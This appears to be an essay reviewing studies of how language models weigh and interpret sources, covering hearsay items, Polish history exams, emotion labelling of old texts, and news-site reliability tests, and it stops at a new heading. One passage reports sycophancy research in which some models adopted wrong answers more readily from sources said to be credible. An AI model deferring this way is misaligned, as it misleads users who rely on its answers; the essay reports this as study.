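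Hazy Research's description of its *hearsay* task illustrates the distinction with an argument over whether Alex is a soccer fan. His remark "I like soccer" is hearsay, because it helps show that he is a fan only if it is true. His remark that Real Madrid is the greatest team in the world is not hearsay, because it shows that he cares about soccer whether or not it is true. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) quotes an item in which Arthur tells Bill in English that he thinks Mary robbed a bank, and a party uses this statement to prove that Arthur knew English.

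Guha and colleagues ran the task in 2023 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4:

| Evidence | Items | Hearsay? | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken out of court, offered for its truth | 29 | Yes | 97% | 97% |
| Gesture or writing, offered for its truth | 12 | Yes | 33% | 75% |
| Statement made in court | 14 | No | 57% | 93% |
| Conduct that communicates nothing | 19 | No | 100% | 100% |
| Out-of-court statement offered for something else | 20 | No | 25% | 45% |

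In the last row, both models did worse than a coin toss. They almost always recognised ordinary hearsay, but they also called most of the other out-of-court remarks hearsay, even though those remarks were quoted for some purpose other than proving that they were true.

The newest notable scores come from *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, June 2026), a paper mainly about auditing damaged parcels. The researchers set aside 64 of the 94 items and simply asked three models whether each was hearsay. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got 82.8% right, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 each got 79.7%. The researchers then gave the models a written sheet of rules and revised it twice.

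With the original rule sheet, Opus got 13 of the 14 items about statements offered for something other than their truth, but only 14 of the 19 on ordinary hearsay. The researchers decided that the models were too quick to exempt remarks about what a speaker knew or felt from the hearsay rule, and tightened the rules. Opus then got 18 of the 19 ordinary items but only 7 of the other 14. On those 14, Haiku fell from 13 to 8 and Kimi from 11 to 4. A further revision explained when a statement matters only because someone made it, and Opus and Haiku then got all 14 right and Kimi got 12.

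In this small but clear case, warnings against one use of a statement made models worse at the other, but the results also show that a written explanation can repair much of the damage. The final overall scores of 90.6% to 93.8% are probably too high, because the researchers based their first revision partly on mistakes that Opus made on the same 64 items. The items have also been public since 2023, so they may have been in the models' training data.

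A model can reach the right answer while skipping the key step in the reasoning. In one of Guha and colleagues' examples, the issue was whether Henry had hit Kelly through careless driving, and the evidence was a bystander's remark that Henry had been on his phone. GPT-4 correctly called this hearsay, but never explained that the truth of the remark matters because being on the phone bears on whether Henry drove carelessly.

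Rewording the questions can change the answers too. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) turned the 94 hearsay items into 5,638 questions, about 60 for each item, as part of a larger test in law, medicine, finance and robotics. They tested nine open-weight models and found that a model could have good average accuracy yet almost never answer every version of an item correctly. Even a model that was right 95% of the time, with its errors falling at random, would get all 60 versions right for only about 5% of items, so the result is less bad than it sounds. But a user sees the answer to only one wording, and another wording might have produced a different answer.

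### From one sentence to an archive

None of these studies covers the strongest proprietary models of late 2026. The KaBLE team tested models from early 2025 or before, Nguyen and Salim tested no closed models, and Zheng and colleagues tested one small closed model. The best current models are unlikely to fail often at confirming a plainly stated belief, since Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B already did so more than nine times in ten. The hearsay results are harder to extrapolate, because a few lines of instruction cut Opus's correct answers from 13 to 7.

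Newspapers and archives also differ from the tests in ways that a better model won't change. KaBLE's false claims are plainly false, and the models can mostly recognize this, so they tend to correct the user. A model has no comparable knowledge of who caused a strike in a small mill town in 1919. This may make it easier for the model to report what the *Courier* said, but it also leaves the model less protected against accepting the paper's account as true. Belief confirmation scores are of little use in measuring that risk.

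The tests also don't detect when a model finds beliefs where there are none. A program that answered yes every time would get a perfect score on KaBLE's belief-confirmation tasks. Reading beliefs into real sources is a common mistake. One of Marino's doctoral students, for example, took an army dispatch as evidence of the British public's state of mind. To test for this mistake, researchers would need questions where the right answer is that the source doesn't show what anyone believed.

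KaBLE also puts the words "Mary believes that" immediately before the belief and the question right after it. In a long newspaper article, the only sign that a sentence is somebody's accusation may be a phrase three paragraphs earlier. Nguyen and Salim suggest putting distracting text between the statement and the question, but they haven't yet tried it.

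## Do models read an old document as a product of its time?

A school history exam is closer to archival work than a question about what Mary believes, because candidates have to reason from extracts of old documents. But they can earn a good mark either by knowing what happened, when and to whom, or through source criticism. Source criticism requires historical knowledge, as Valla's objection to the word "satraps" did, but someone can know a lot of history and still accept a document's claims without question.

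### The Polish school-leaving exam

Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Historical Time?*, gave eight models the 2023, 2024 and 2025 history exams from the *Matura*, which Polish pupils take at the end of secondary school. Two models came from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The newest were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. Each model answered 112 short questions three times and wrote essays on every topic. An experienced examiner checked the marks.

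Human candidates averaged 44.1% over the three years. The models averaged between 88% and 93% depending on the year, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 96.6% overall. This is good evidence that the models know more of the syllabus than most school-leavers. (The papers and official answers are online, so the models may have seen some of them in training.)

About 8% of the short answers scored zero. The researchers read the failed questions and found two recurring errors. One, which they call *source decontextualization*, is reasoning from what a source says instead of treating the source as an object of historical analysis. For example, a model would make this error if it were asked whose interests the *Courier*'s article served and described the foreign agitators. The other, *temporal disorientation*, is naming the right people or ideas but putting them in the wrong period or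 order.

### Which events came later?

The researchers illustrate source decontextualization with question 7 of *Egzamin maturalny Formuła 2023 Historia* (2024), a history exam from Poland's Central Examination Board (CKE). Candidates read two extracts from a medieval chronicle by a writer historians call Gallus Anonymus. In extract A, Henry V of Germany is about to enter Poland with a strong army. He demands that its ruler take back a rebellious brother and pay a yearly tribute, and the ruler refuses. In extract B, the chronicler discusses a king who lost Poland after he had a treacherous bishop mutilated. Candidates must use information from both extracts to decide which one describes later events.

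The answer is A, because Henry's campaign took place in 1109 and King Bolesław II lost his throne in 1079. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 passed. The other six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored zero on all three attempts. Trzoss and colleagues explain that these six compared what the extracts said rather than considering the author's context, and so treated the extracts "as evidence about the world".

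But question 7 asks when two events happened, and its instructions tell candidates to use what the extracts contain. The author's context can't settle the dates, because one man wrote both extracts in the same book. Candidates have to accept the chronicle's testimony that Henry sent an ultimatum and that a king punished a bishop, and then work out which rulers these were. So failures on this question are poor evidence for the diagnosis.

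A more charitable reading is that how the chronicler wrote may offer a clue. He says that the story of the expulsion would take too long to tell, but he gives the other ruler's defiant reply at length, which might suggest that he lived closer to Henry's campaign. The clue is weak, since chroniclers often invented speeches, and nobody needed it to answer the question.

It is also unclear what the six models got wrong. CKE's marking scheme for the following year, *Zasady oceniania rozwiązań zadań* (2025), gives the single point for questions of this type only if the candidate both decides correctly and justifies the decision from the sources. If examiners applied the same rule in 2024, a model could have chosen A and still scored zero. Trzoss and colleagues describe the failed answers but don't reproduce them, so readers can't tell whether the models misidentified a king, put the two reigns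 in the wrong order or gave an incomplete justification.

### Which document came first?

Question 11.2 of CKE's *Egzamin maturalny Formuła 2023 Historia* (2025) fits the diagnosis better. Candidates see extracts from three constitutions, without names or dates, and must say which document came first. One extract gives legislative power to a Congress, another gives executive power to a Directory of five members, and the third declares the king's person sacred and sets up a royal council. The earliest is the American constitution of 1787, followed by the Polish one of 1791 and the French one of 1795. Both Gemini models and Grok 4 answered correctly every time, GPT-5.4 did so once in three attempts, and the other four models never did.

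Here the question is about the documents themselves. Guessing from content alone that the document with a sacred king must be the oldest, because monarchies came before republics, would be a clear case of source decontextualization.

However, Trzoss and colleagues report that the models recognised the documents but put them in the wrong order, which sounds at least as much like temporal disorientation. The question also requires very little source criticism, since a candidate can get the point by recognising three famous constitutions and knowing their dates, without saying who drafted them or why. It is hard to believe that Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't know that the American constitution is the oldest of the three, which is another reason to want to see the answers.

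A few other questions come closer to source criticism. Question 24 of 2023 is about whether two sources belonged to the same propaganda campaign in communist Poland, so it concerns why people made them. The models' low average score, 46%, may be the study's best evidence that they have trouble recognizing a source's purpose, but the question also requires detailed knowledge of post-war Poland, a period on which their scores varied widely.

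Question 13 of the 2025 exam requires candidates to use a source as evidence of its time. An early nineteenth-century letter-writer threatens to send 300 men to destroy a factory owner's "hateful" machines, and candidates have to explain the social motives behind that word. CKE accepts the answer that the writer saw the machines as a threat to workers' jobs, which candidates can give without deciding whether the machines actually put anyone out of work. The question isn't among the three hardest for the models.

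The exam board's labels don't help much in finding such questions. Its marking scheme lists "assesses the usefulness of a source" among the skills for a question that asks what purpose a Roman aqueduct served besides being a bridge.

The label therefore rests on very few questions. Question 7 alone produced 18 of the 55 zero scores on the 2024 paper, and question 11.2 produced 14 of the 100 on the 2025 paper. Those 18 zeros came from six models that failed three times each, possibly by making the same mistake, so they are much weaker evidence than 18 failures on different questions would be. The study shows that some good models fail some questions about old documents, but it can't show how often ignoring a document's origin causes those failures. It also doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

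The essays may be more revealing, because on some topics a good candidate should reject the proposed thesis or accept it only in part. One such thesis was that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. GPT-5.4 wrongly agreed in 67% of its essays on these topics, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 11%. (The percentages are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests only nine essays per model.) This made almost no difference to the examiners' scores. Essays that argued the wrong way averaged 14.68 points out of 15, and those that argued correctly averaged 14.69. Accepting an examiner's thesis isn't the same as accepting a source's claim, but these results show that a model can write a well-informed history essay without questioning a claim it is given.

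### Two disagreements about seventeenth-century texts

Economic historians increasingly use models to label far more old texts than they could read themselves. Johansen, Koschnick and Vedel (2026), in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, tested this on 200 random paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 which of six emotions each paragraph expressed and whether it was ironic, and labelled the same paragraphs themselves. Labelling a text this way treats it as evidence of its writer's attitude.

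GPT-5.5 agreed with the researchers on 94% of the emotion labels. That figure flatters it, because most paragraphs don't express any given emotion. If 10 paragraphs out of 200 are ironic, a model that never reports irony will be right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore also use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported cases that are real) with recall (the share of real cases that the model finds):

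$$F_1 = 2\cdot\frac{\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

GPT-5.5's F1 score was 0.69 overall and 0.60 for irony. These scores reflect how much the model's labels differ from the researchers' labels, which the researchers accept could be wrong. So they investigated where two disputed paragraphs came from.

The first is from a letter by Thomas Forde, a Royalist, about the execution of Charles I. Forde writes that the men who most wanted the king dead now wish him alive again, and are ready to engrave on his statue the motto from the statue of the Roman Brutus, *Utinam viveres* ("if only you were living"). GPT-5.5 labelled the paragraph angry and sad, while the researchers labelled it sad and ironic.

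They traced the motto to the Roman biographer Suetonius. Romans wrote it on the statue of the Brutus who had driven out their kings, at a time when they feared that Julius Caesar would become king. Forde was therefore using a republican slogan to mourn a king. The reading is convincing, though another historian might call Forde's use of the motto bitter rather than ironic.

Johansen and colleagues also note that Forde wrote the letter in the late 1650s but altered his correspondence before publishing it in 1660, the year the monarchy returned. Besides affecting the irony label, this makes the printed letter better evidence of how a Royalist wanted to sound in 1660 than of how he felt a few years earlier. It is poor evidence that the king's enemies had changed their minds, because we would have to take Forde's word about people he opposed.

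The second paragraph comes from a 1647 pamphlet by Matthew Hopkins, a witch-finder whose campaign contributed to the execution of more than a hundred people. Hopkins prints his critics' objections as numbered queries and answers each one. The paragraph begins near the end of one answer, where he describes witches who were hanged for sending the Devil "like a Beare" to kill him. It continues into the next query, an objection that many poor people are condemned for marks on their bodies that are only natural warts.

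GPT-5.5 detected sadness but no anger, while the researchers detected anger and fear. They argue that any sadness belongs to the objection, which Hopkins printed to rebut it, and that he shows no regret about the hangings. If they are right, GPT-5.5 attributed his critics' feelings to him, much as a program can confuse a claim's author with its fact-checker in a ClaimReview record.

Some of the fault lies with how the researchers prepared the text. They split the books at line breaks, which ran Hopkins and his critics together in one paragraph. The abbreviation "Quer. 5." appears where the speaker changes, so GPT-5.5 did have a clue. But it had only that paragraph, while the researchers, as they acknowledge, consulted the whole pamphlet and modern scholarship on Hopkins. Their comparison is decent evidence against labelling isolated paragraphs in bulk, but it doesn't show how well GPT-5.5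 would read the whole pamphlet.

### Why uneven errors distort a count

One wrong label matters little to a historian who is counting attitudes across thousands of texts. Errors that are more common in some periods matter much more. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the texts from some period mock foreigners. A model detects a share $s$ of these and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest. The fraction it reports is

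$$m = sp + f(1-p)$$

If the model flags real cases at the same rate $s$ in two periods, and other cases at the same rate $f$, the reported change is $(s-f)$ times the real change. The historian will underestimate the change, but she will get its direction right as long as $s$ is greater than $f$.

That protection disappears if the model reads one period better than another. Suppose 20% of texts mock foreigners in both 1650 and 1900, and the model never mistakes other texts for mockery. It detects 40% of the mockery in the 1650 texts, where the irony is unfamiliar, and 90% in the 1900 texts. It will therefore report rates of 8% and 18%, and the historian will conclude that mockery more than doubled when the true rate stayed the same. Collecting more texts would make her more confident in this wrong conclusion.

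Johansen and colleagues have some evidence that errors vary with period. They took 200 modern texts that people had labelled for emotion, had a language model rewrite them in the styles of earlier periods, and gave the rewritten versions to a smaller program built to classify emotions. The program did much worse as the style became more archaic. The rewriting may have muted some emotions, but it probably also produced easier English than real old books contain.

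Language can matter too. *A Cross-Lingual Analysis of Bias in Large Language Models Using Romanian History* (2025) found that models' answers on disputed topics differed between Romanian, Hungarian and Russian. The study tested what models assert about history, not how they label documents, but a historian comparing the Romanian and Hungarian press should worry that labels might also vary with language. Genre could also skew a comparison. If one party's pamphleteers often quoted their opponents before answering them, a model that confuses the speakers would distort that party's attitudes more than its rival's.

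Johansen and colleagues recommend correcting such counts with a small random sample that experts have labelled. The historian lets the model label everything, measures how far it is off on the experts' sample, and subtracts that average error from its overall result. They demonstrate a version of this with the incomes of 3,271 taxpayers in Stockholm in 1920, using a simple program that guesses each person's sex from their first name. The program was right 81% of the time, but it mistook many women for men. Using its guesses, they estimated that women typically earned about 49% of what men did, when the true figure was 44%. After they corrected the estimate with the recorded sex of 326 randomly chosen people, it also came to 44%, and it was more precise than an estimate from those 326 people alone. The method works even with a biased model, provided that the sample is random and the experts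 are right. For attitudes in old texts, being right requires source criticism, so Johansen and colleagues want historians to examine a source's author, intentions and setting before anyone labels it. The correction also repairs only the total, and GPT-5.5's label for Hopkins would still be wrong. (They mention models trained only on old texts as another option, but expect them to be less capable.)

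### What history benchmarks leave out

*Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProHist-Bench, an attempt to test professional historical skills directly. It has 400 questions about the examinations that imperial China used to select officials for more than 1,300 years. Historians wrote 10,891 marking criteria, and another language model checked each answer against them. The best of 18 models scored 28 out of 100 on questions about terms, facts and historical reasoning. With better prompts, the top models averaged about 34, compared with 29 for some 20 history professors and doctoral students working from memory and 61 when they could use books.

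These low scores mostly measure knowledge of history. About 59% of the criteria concern organising facts, and none of the nine categories specifically covers a source's provenance, its author's position or its purpose. Individual criteria may touch on these, but Gao and colleagues don't report a score for them. The marking scheme also deducts points for inventing a source, which checks whether a document exists rather than what it can show.

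The nearest category is *evidentiary reasoning*, where no model met more than 38% of the criteria. To do well, a model has to support its conclusions with credible historical examples. It could do that and still misuse a source, for example by citing a real regulation as proof that officials obeyed it.

Models did even worse on *viewpoint integration*, where none met more than 23% of the criteria. Gao and colleagues define this category as presenting recent scholarship and connecting different scholars' views, but they interpret the low scores as an inability to resolve conflicting historical records. A model might fail because it hasn't read the latest Chinese journals, and reading them might not enable it to decide between two chronicles.

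The models were much better at writing as if they lived in the past. In one task they had to write an examination essay as a candidate of a particular dynasty, using the right form and avoiding forbidden characters, such as those in an emperor's name. Fifteen of the 18 models met at least 74% of the criteria for reasoning within the period. So they know a lot about what the period expected of a writer. Critics need the same knowledge, but they have to use it to judge which parts of somebody else's text the writer believed and which he included because the examiners required them.

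Another benchmark, from *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), pairs factual accounts of contested events with revisionist ones, which can help show whether a model will repeat a false version of history. But a model could pass by knowing the accepted version, without being able to explain who promoted the revisionist one or what it reveals about them.

One sample question from ProHist-Bench asks how the Qing dynasty's entry inspections prevented cheating. A model can answer by describing the searches the regulations required. A critical historian would first ask whether the regulations show that the searches worked, or only that officials were worried about cheating.

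## Do models give more weight to reliable sources, and is that enough?

An answer engine often retrieves pages that disagree, and the model writing the answer has to decide how much to believe each one. Anyone who uses sources as testimony should normally give more weight to those with a better track record. In 2026, several research groups tested whether models do this, mostly by keeping a claim the same and changing who makes it.

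### Learn2Discern

One of the largest of these tests is Learn2Discern, which Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (July 2026) describe in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. Each trial has four steps:

1. The model answers a question whose true answer is a number.
2. The researchers multiply the true answer by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3 to produce a claim.
3. They tell the model that a particular news site gave that number, and ask what it thinks now.
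4. They compare the revised answer with the first one.

The study used 132 news sites, with equal numbers of reliable and unreliable sites at each of three levels of popularity. The reliability scores come from Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), who combined several sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*.

In an example with invented numbers, a model is asked how many pupils Haiti had per teacher in 1984. The true answer is 40, and the model answers 30. The researchers double the true answer and tell the model that a site with a reliability score of 0.9 gives the figure as 80. The model changes its answer to 50, a shift of 20. If the same claim came from a site with a score of 0.3, a model that gives more weight to reliable sources would shift less, perhaps only to 35.

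**Source discernment** means changing an answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one. Ashkinaze and colleagues measure it across many trials as

$$\rho\big(|P_1-P_2|,\,R\big)$$

where $P_1$ is the first answer, $P_2$ is the revised one, $R$ is the site's reliability and $\rho$ is a rank correlation. A score of 1 would mean that the biggest changes always followed the most reliable sites, and 0 would mean no relationship.

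Over about 670,000 trials, the 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06, which is close to chance. When two sites made the same claim about the same question, models shifted more for the more reliable site only 51% or 52% of the time, counting ties as half. Overall, the size of the shifts followed a site's popularity (0.07) more closely than its reliability (0.03), though both figures are tiny.

The newest model tested, GPT-5, is now more than a year old. It scored 0.03, below the older GPT-4o's 0.06, but it was better at keeping answers that were already right.

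The researchers paired claims with sites regardless of reliability, so the reliable sites in the experiment were right no more often than the others. A model that ignored the sites and judged each number by its plausibility would have done just as well. I don't think this undermines the test, because the models had no information about the pairing, and giving more weight to reliable sites would help on the real web.

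A model might also reasonably discount a claim because it has only the user's word that a site made it. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested this by telling GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini that the models themselves had found the claim in a web search. Source discernment didn't change significantly.

### Misjudging a source, or ignoring the judgement

A model could score badly because it can't identify reliable sites, or because it can but doesn't use that information. To distinguish these causes, the researchers asked models to rate each site's reliability from 0 to 1 before revising their answers. In the same prompt, they instructed the models to change their answers a lot for highly reliable sources and very little for unreliable ones.

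Source discernment rose to 0.089, about three times the usual figure but still low. The models judged the sites moderately well, with ratings that had a correlation of 0.41 with the expert scores. When the researchers replaced the expert scores with the models' own ratings, the correlation with the size of the changes rose to 0.46. Because both correlations are well short of 1, the researchers conclude that models misjudge sites and also don't fully follow their own ratings.

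The 0.46 may overstate how much the models weighed a site's reliability. They rated each site after seeing its claim, so a model that found 80 pupils per teacher absurd could have given the site a lower rating for that reason and also left its answer unchanged. The low rating would then seem to explain the unchanged answer, when the absurd claim had caused both.

Later tests found the same gap in newer models. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (October 2026), Zhang, Jiang and Lu put the sources' track records in the prompt, so the model didn't have to remember a site's reputation. The prompt described two observers who disagreed about something, such as where an object was. One had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swapped the records and measured how much more often the model chose an observer when that observer had the better record.

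| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

Zhang and colleagues don't treat any choice as correct, since the dispute stays unresolved. But the two reports were otherwise equally good, so a model that has to pick one should always pick the report from the observer with the better record. GPT-6 Sol always did, while Qwen3.8 27B ignored information it could easily recite. So at least one recent model can weigh sources well when the prompt contains their records, but this doesn't establish how well it would weigh 132 real news sites.

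Telling the model how to use the records helped Qwen3.5 27B a lot but hardly changed the smaller Qwen3.5 9B. In the 27B model, the effect of the swap rose from 1 point to 26 when the prompt restated the relevant facts, and to 64 when it also organised them and included a rule for weighing evidence. These results suggest that the explicit rule in Learn2Discern's rating prompt may have mattered as much as the rating.

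Giving more weight to reliable sources doesn't always improve a model's answers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. In a further test, half the suggested answers were right. Opus 5 accepted 21% of suggestions from the user and 27% from a credible source, while Sonnet 5 accepted 78% and 98%. Opus's apparent resistance to bad information was therefore partly a tendency to reject suggestions whatever their source.

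Models can also fail to use what they know about a report's content. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a customer survey with an impossibly narrow margin of error. The model always spotted the problem when it reviewed the claim by itself. But when the claim appeared in a discussion among four sources, it shifted the model's estimate about as much as a claim with valid statistics did.

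Pradhan and Goley say that telling models to check the statistics produced blanket scepticism. That description seems too harsh for Opus 4.5. On a scale where 1 means following the source completely, its reliance on impossible figures fell by 0.24 and its reliance on valid ones by only 0.05.

### Invented sources and familiar mastheads

Learn2Discern used real sites, so its scores depend partly on what the models' training data contained about them. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (January 2026) avoided this in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing the sources. They gave 13 open-weight models 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and products. A pair might contain two birth dates for the same woman, one from a fictional civil registry and one from a social media user. They measured how much naming the sources shifted each model's probabilities for the two answers.

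Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government bodies and newspapers to individuals and social media users, and government usually came first. Preferring the government is sensible for a birth date, because registries exist to record births, but it would be a poor rule for deciding whether the police had fired on strikers, because the government is a party to that dispute. Schuster and colleagues accept that no ranking suits every context. They cite an experiment published in 1951 in which Americans considered the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer a more credible source on atomic submarines than *Pravda*, the Soviet newspaper.

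Every model also reversed this preference when the same social media user's information appeared twice, favoring it over the government's. Attributing a single copy to two users had much less effect, so the models mostly responded to repeated text rather than the number of witnesses. Combining fine-tuning with a prompt about credibility reduced this weakness by up to 79% in one small model.

Asking a model which sources it trusts isn't a safe substitute for watching what it does. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model favoured one kind of source when answering questions but named the other kind as more credible.

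Liao and Cao (*Brand-as-Memory*, July 2026) tested real mastheads on seven models that can read images. They made images of news pages using six neutral articles and the names of eight outlets, then asked the models, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" They recorded the log-odds of "yes", which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no".

In the main model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the *New York Times* scored +6.3, which means the model favoured "yes" by about 550 to 1. The *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, scored −4.6, or about 100 to 1 in favour of "no". The model's ranking correlated at 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets. This is a rough estimate because it covers only eight outlets, and the 95% interval runs from 0.26 to 1. The model also rated the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse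 of the website's order.

The researchers then made well-sourced and badly sourced versions of the articles. The outlet's name affected the answer about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the sourcing. Badly sourced articles were still judged credible under a trusted outlet's name, and well-sourced ones not credible under a distrusted outlet's name.

Liao and Cao treat this as a failure to judge the evidence, but they asked whether the *source* was credible, and one article is weak evidence of that compared with an outlet's whole reputation. When they asked whether the article cited specific named sources, the same model relied on the text and almost ignored the outlet's name. So the model could use the name for one question and set it aside for another, which is roughly what the functional view of sources requires.

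A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet cut the influence of the outlet's name by 89%. That instruction might help a fact-checker, but it would be bad advice for a historian, who can't use an editorial to show what any particular group of people thought without knowing which newspaper published it.

### Does the weight change with the subject?

Even for testimony, a source can be reliable on one subject and useless on another. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that Learn2Discern can't measure this, because ratings by both source and subject aren't available at scale. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (November 2026) invented a village called Harrow to vary the subject.

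Two villagers, Oren and Teo, forecast the river's level each week. One is right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Then one of them explains a local event, such as a summer fever, which he might blame on the goat pens or on the spirits of the burial ground. Six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated the truth of each explanation from 0 to 100.

Five of the six models gave a natural explanation 18 to 30 points more credence when it came from the better forecaster. For spiritual explanations, the difference was never more than 6 points. Llama 3.3 70B used the forecasting record for new river forecasts but barely used it for either kind of explanation.

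Spiritual explanations started near zero, so a villager's record had little room to change them. To check whether this explained the gap, Guan told the models that they lived in Harrow and that spirits existed there. The gap remained in four of the five models and disappeared in Qwen3.5 27B. This is decent evidence that most of these models take into account what a record is relevant to. It doesn't settle whether they judge relevance correctly, since a man who can forecast a river doesn't obviously know what causes fevers.

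Guan also adapted two experiments on people:

- *Who makes the statement.* People on average found vague New Age statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader (4.34 against 3.69 on a seven-point scale). The models mostly preferred the spiritual leader. When Guan rewrote the statements in equally empty physics vocabulary, they mostly switched to the physicist.
- *What an expert admits.* When a trusted expert called the mechanism behind a religious belief "a mystery", people's confidence in the belief fell by 0.61 points. Models playing those same people changed by between −0.25 and +0.09. For scientific beliefs, the models' confidence fell by 1.01 to 1.58 points, compared with 1.13 for people.

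These results suggest that a fixed score per source is too simple, but they all concern testimony. If Oren blames the spirits of the burial ground, his statement is poor evidence about the fever but good evidence that he believes in spirits, or wants his neighbours to think he does. Guan asked only whether the explanations were true, so a model could get sensible scores throughout and still have nothing useful to report about what Harrow's villagers believed.

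### Why one reliability score cannot guide both uses

Suppose a system gives the *Courier*, the invented mill-town paper, a score of 0.2 and a careful news agency a score of 0.9. A user who asks what caused the 1919 strike should get an answer that relies more on the agency. If she asks how the mill's owners explained the strike, the *Courier* may be the better source, because its owner was one of them. One fixed score per source can't rank the agency first for one question and the *Courier* first for the other. More accurate scores won't fix this, because they would lower the *Courier*'s ranking further for both questions.

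Likelihood ratios have the same problem. One article has a different ratio for each hypothesis, so a single number can't represent them all.

The agency could still help with the second question if its reporter interviewed the owners, because its article would then be good testimony about what they said. But if the agency never asked them, its high score can't make up for that. The *Courier*'s low score doesn't make its page a worse record of what its owner was willing to print.

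Slanted coverage can carry information about its audience's opinions. In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) further trained copies of BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, on COVID-19 coverage from Fox News, CNN, NPR or the *New York Times*. They turned survey questions into sentences with a gap to fill, for example with "necessary" or "unnecessary" in a sentence about closing most businesses. The copies' scores for each answer had a correlation of 0.46 with the share of that outlet's audience who chose it in surveys from 2020, compared with 0.27 for BERT without the extra training.

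A correlation of 0.46 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Because it pools all the outlets, it doesn't show that Fox's coverage predicts Fox's audience better than CNN's would. It still suggests that a filter that removes partisan outlets discards useful evidence when the question is about opinion.

### What a test by source and purpose would need

Learn2Discern already has questions about opinion. A thousand of its test questions come from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their views since 1972. One example is what percentage of Americans saw God as a judge in 1973.

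These questions still test how the model uses a source as testimony. A news site supposedly reports a survey result of 30%, and the model has to decide whether to believe it. A general reliability score is a reasonable guide there, since an outlet that misreports crime figures may misreport surveys too. To test how the model uses a source as a trace, researchers would have to show it something people published at the time and ask what it reveals about their opinions.

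Take the survey's question about requiring a police permit to buy a gun. Suppose researchers wrote a realistic 1985 editorial for a gun owners' magazine, declaring that permit laws had never prevented a crime. They could ask three questions, each in a separate conversation:

- Have permit laws prevented any crimes?
- What percentage of gun owners opposed permit laws in 1985?
- What percentage of all Americans opposed them?

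The editorial should hardly change the model's answer to the first question. It should matter more for the second, and probably less for the third, because most Americans didn't read the magazine. The researchers would then repeat the questions with a careful criminologist's report on permit laws. That report should matter most for the first question.

Let $w(s,q)$ be the weight that a model gives source $s$ on question $q$, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for following it completely. The test could then calculate

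$$D=\big[w(\text{editorial},\text{opinion})-w(\text{report},\text{opinion})\big]-\big[w(\text{editorial},\text{crime})-w(\text{report},\text{crime})\big]$$

where "opinion" is the question about gun owners. A model that gave each source one fixed weight would score exactly zero, however accurate those weights were. A model that adjusted to the question would have a positive score.

The researchers shouldn't assume that the magazine represents gun owners' views, because its editor may be much more hostile to permits than his readers. The survey also records whether people have guns at home, so it can supply the true percentages. Researchers could work out how much weight each kind of source deserves by collecting many real editorials and checking how well they predicted such percentages, much as Chu and colleagues did with news coverage. The test would then also catch models that give too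 much weight to a partisan source's account of its own side.

### A general score as a default

One reasonable objection is that most people ask chatbots about facts, for which a general reliability score works well enough. Experts largely agree on which news sites are better, according to Lin and colleagues, who compared six sets of ratings and combined them into scores for 11,520 sites. Such scores are also easy to get. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* score more than 35,000 sources from 0 to 100, and the company lists AI providers among its users. People also want models to consider reliability. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' survey of American chatbot users, 96% of the 144 people who saw the final wording agreed that a chatbot should change its answer more for a more reliable source.

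I think the reply is right about factual questions. When a model knows nothing about a site's record on a particular subject, the site's general record is the best guide available. The benefit may be modest, though. In a small preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), asking a model to first assess the trustworthiness of retrieved documents raised its score on a test of common misconceptions only from 85.03 to 85.19.

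The score's effect depends on when a system applies it. If a search tool drops every site below 60 before the model sees any pages, the model can't quote the *Courier* even for a user who asks what the *Courier* printed. The tool could instead give the model the page, its score and the owner's name. The model could then discount the accusation when a user asks what caused the strike, and quote it when she asks how the owners explained it. NewsGuard already records who owns each site, so a tool that uses its scores could get the owner's name from NewsGuard too.

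## What goes wrong when answer engines retrieve pages that report false beliefs?

A careful source can describe a false belief at length without endorsing it. An answer engine that finds such a source may repeat the belief as fact and cite a respectable book for it, as Google's did in May 2024.

### One Muslim president

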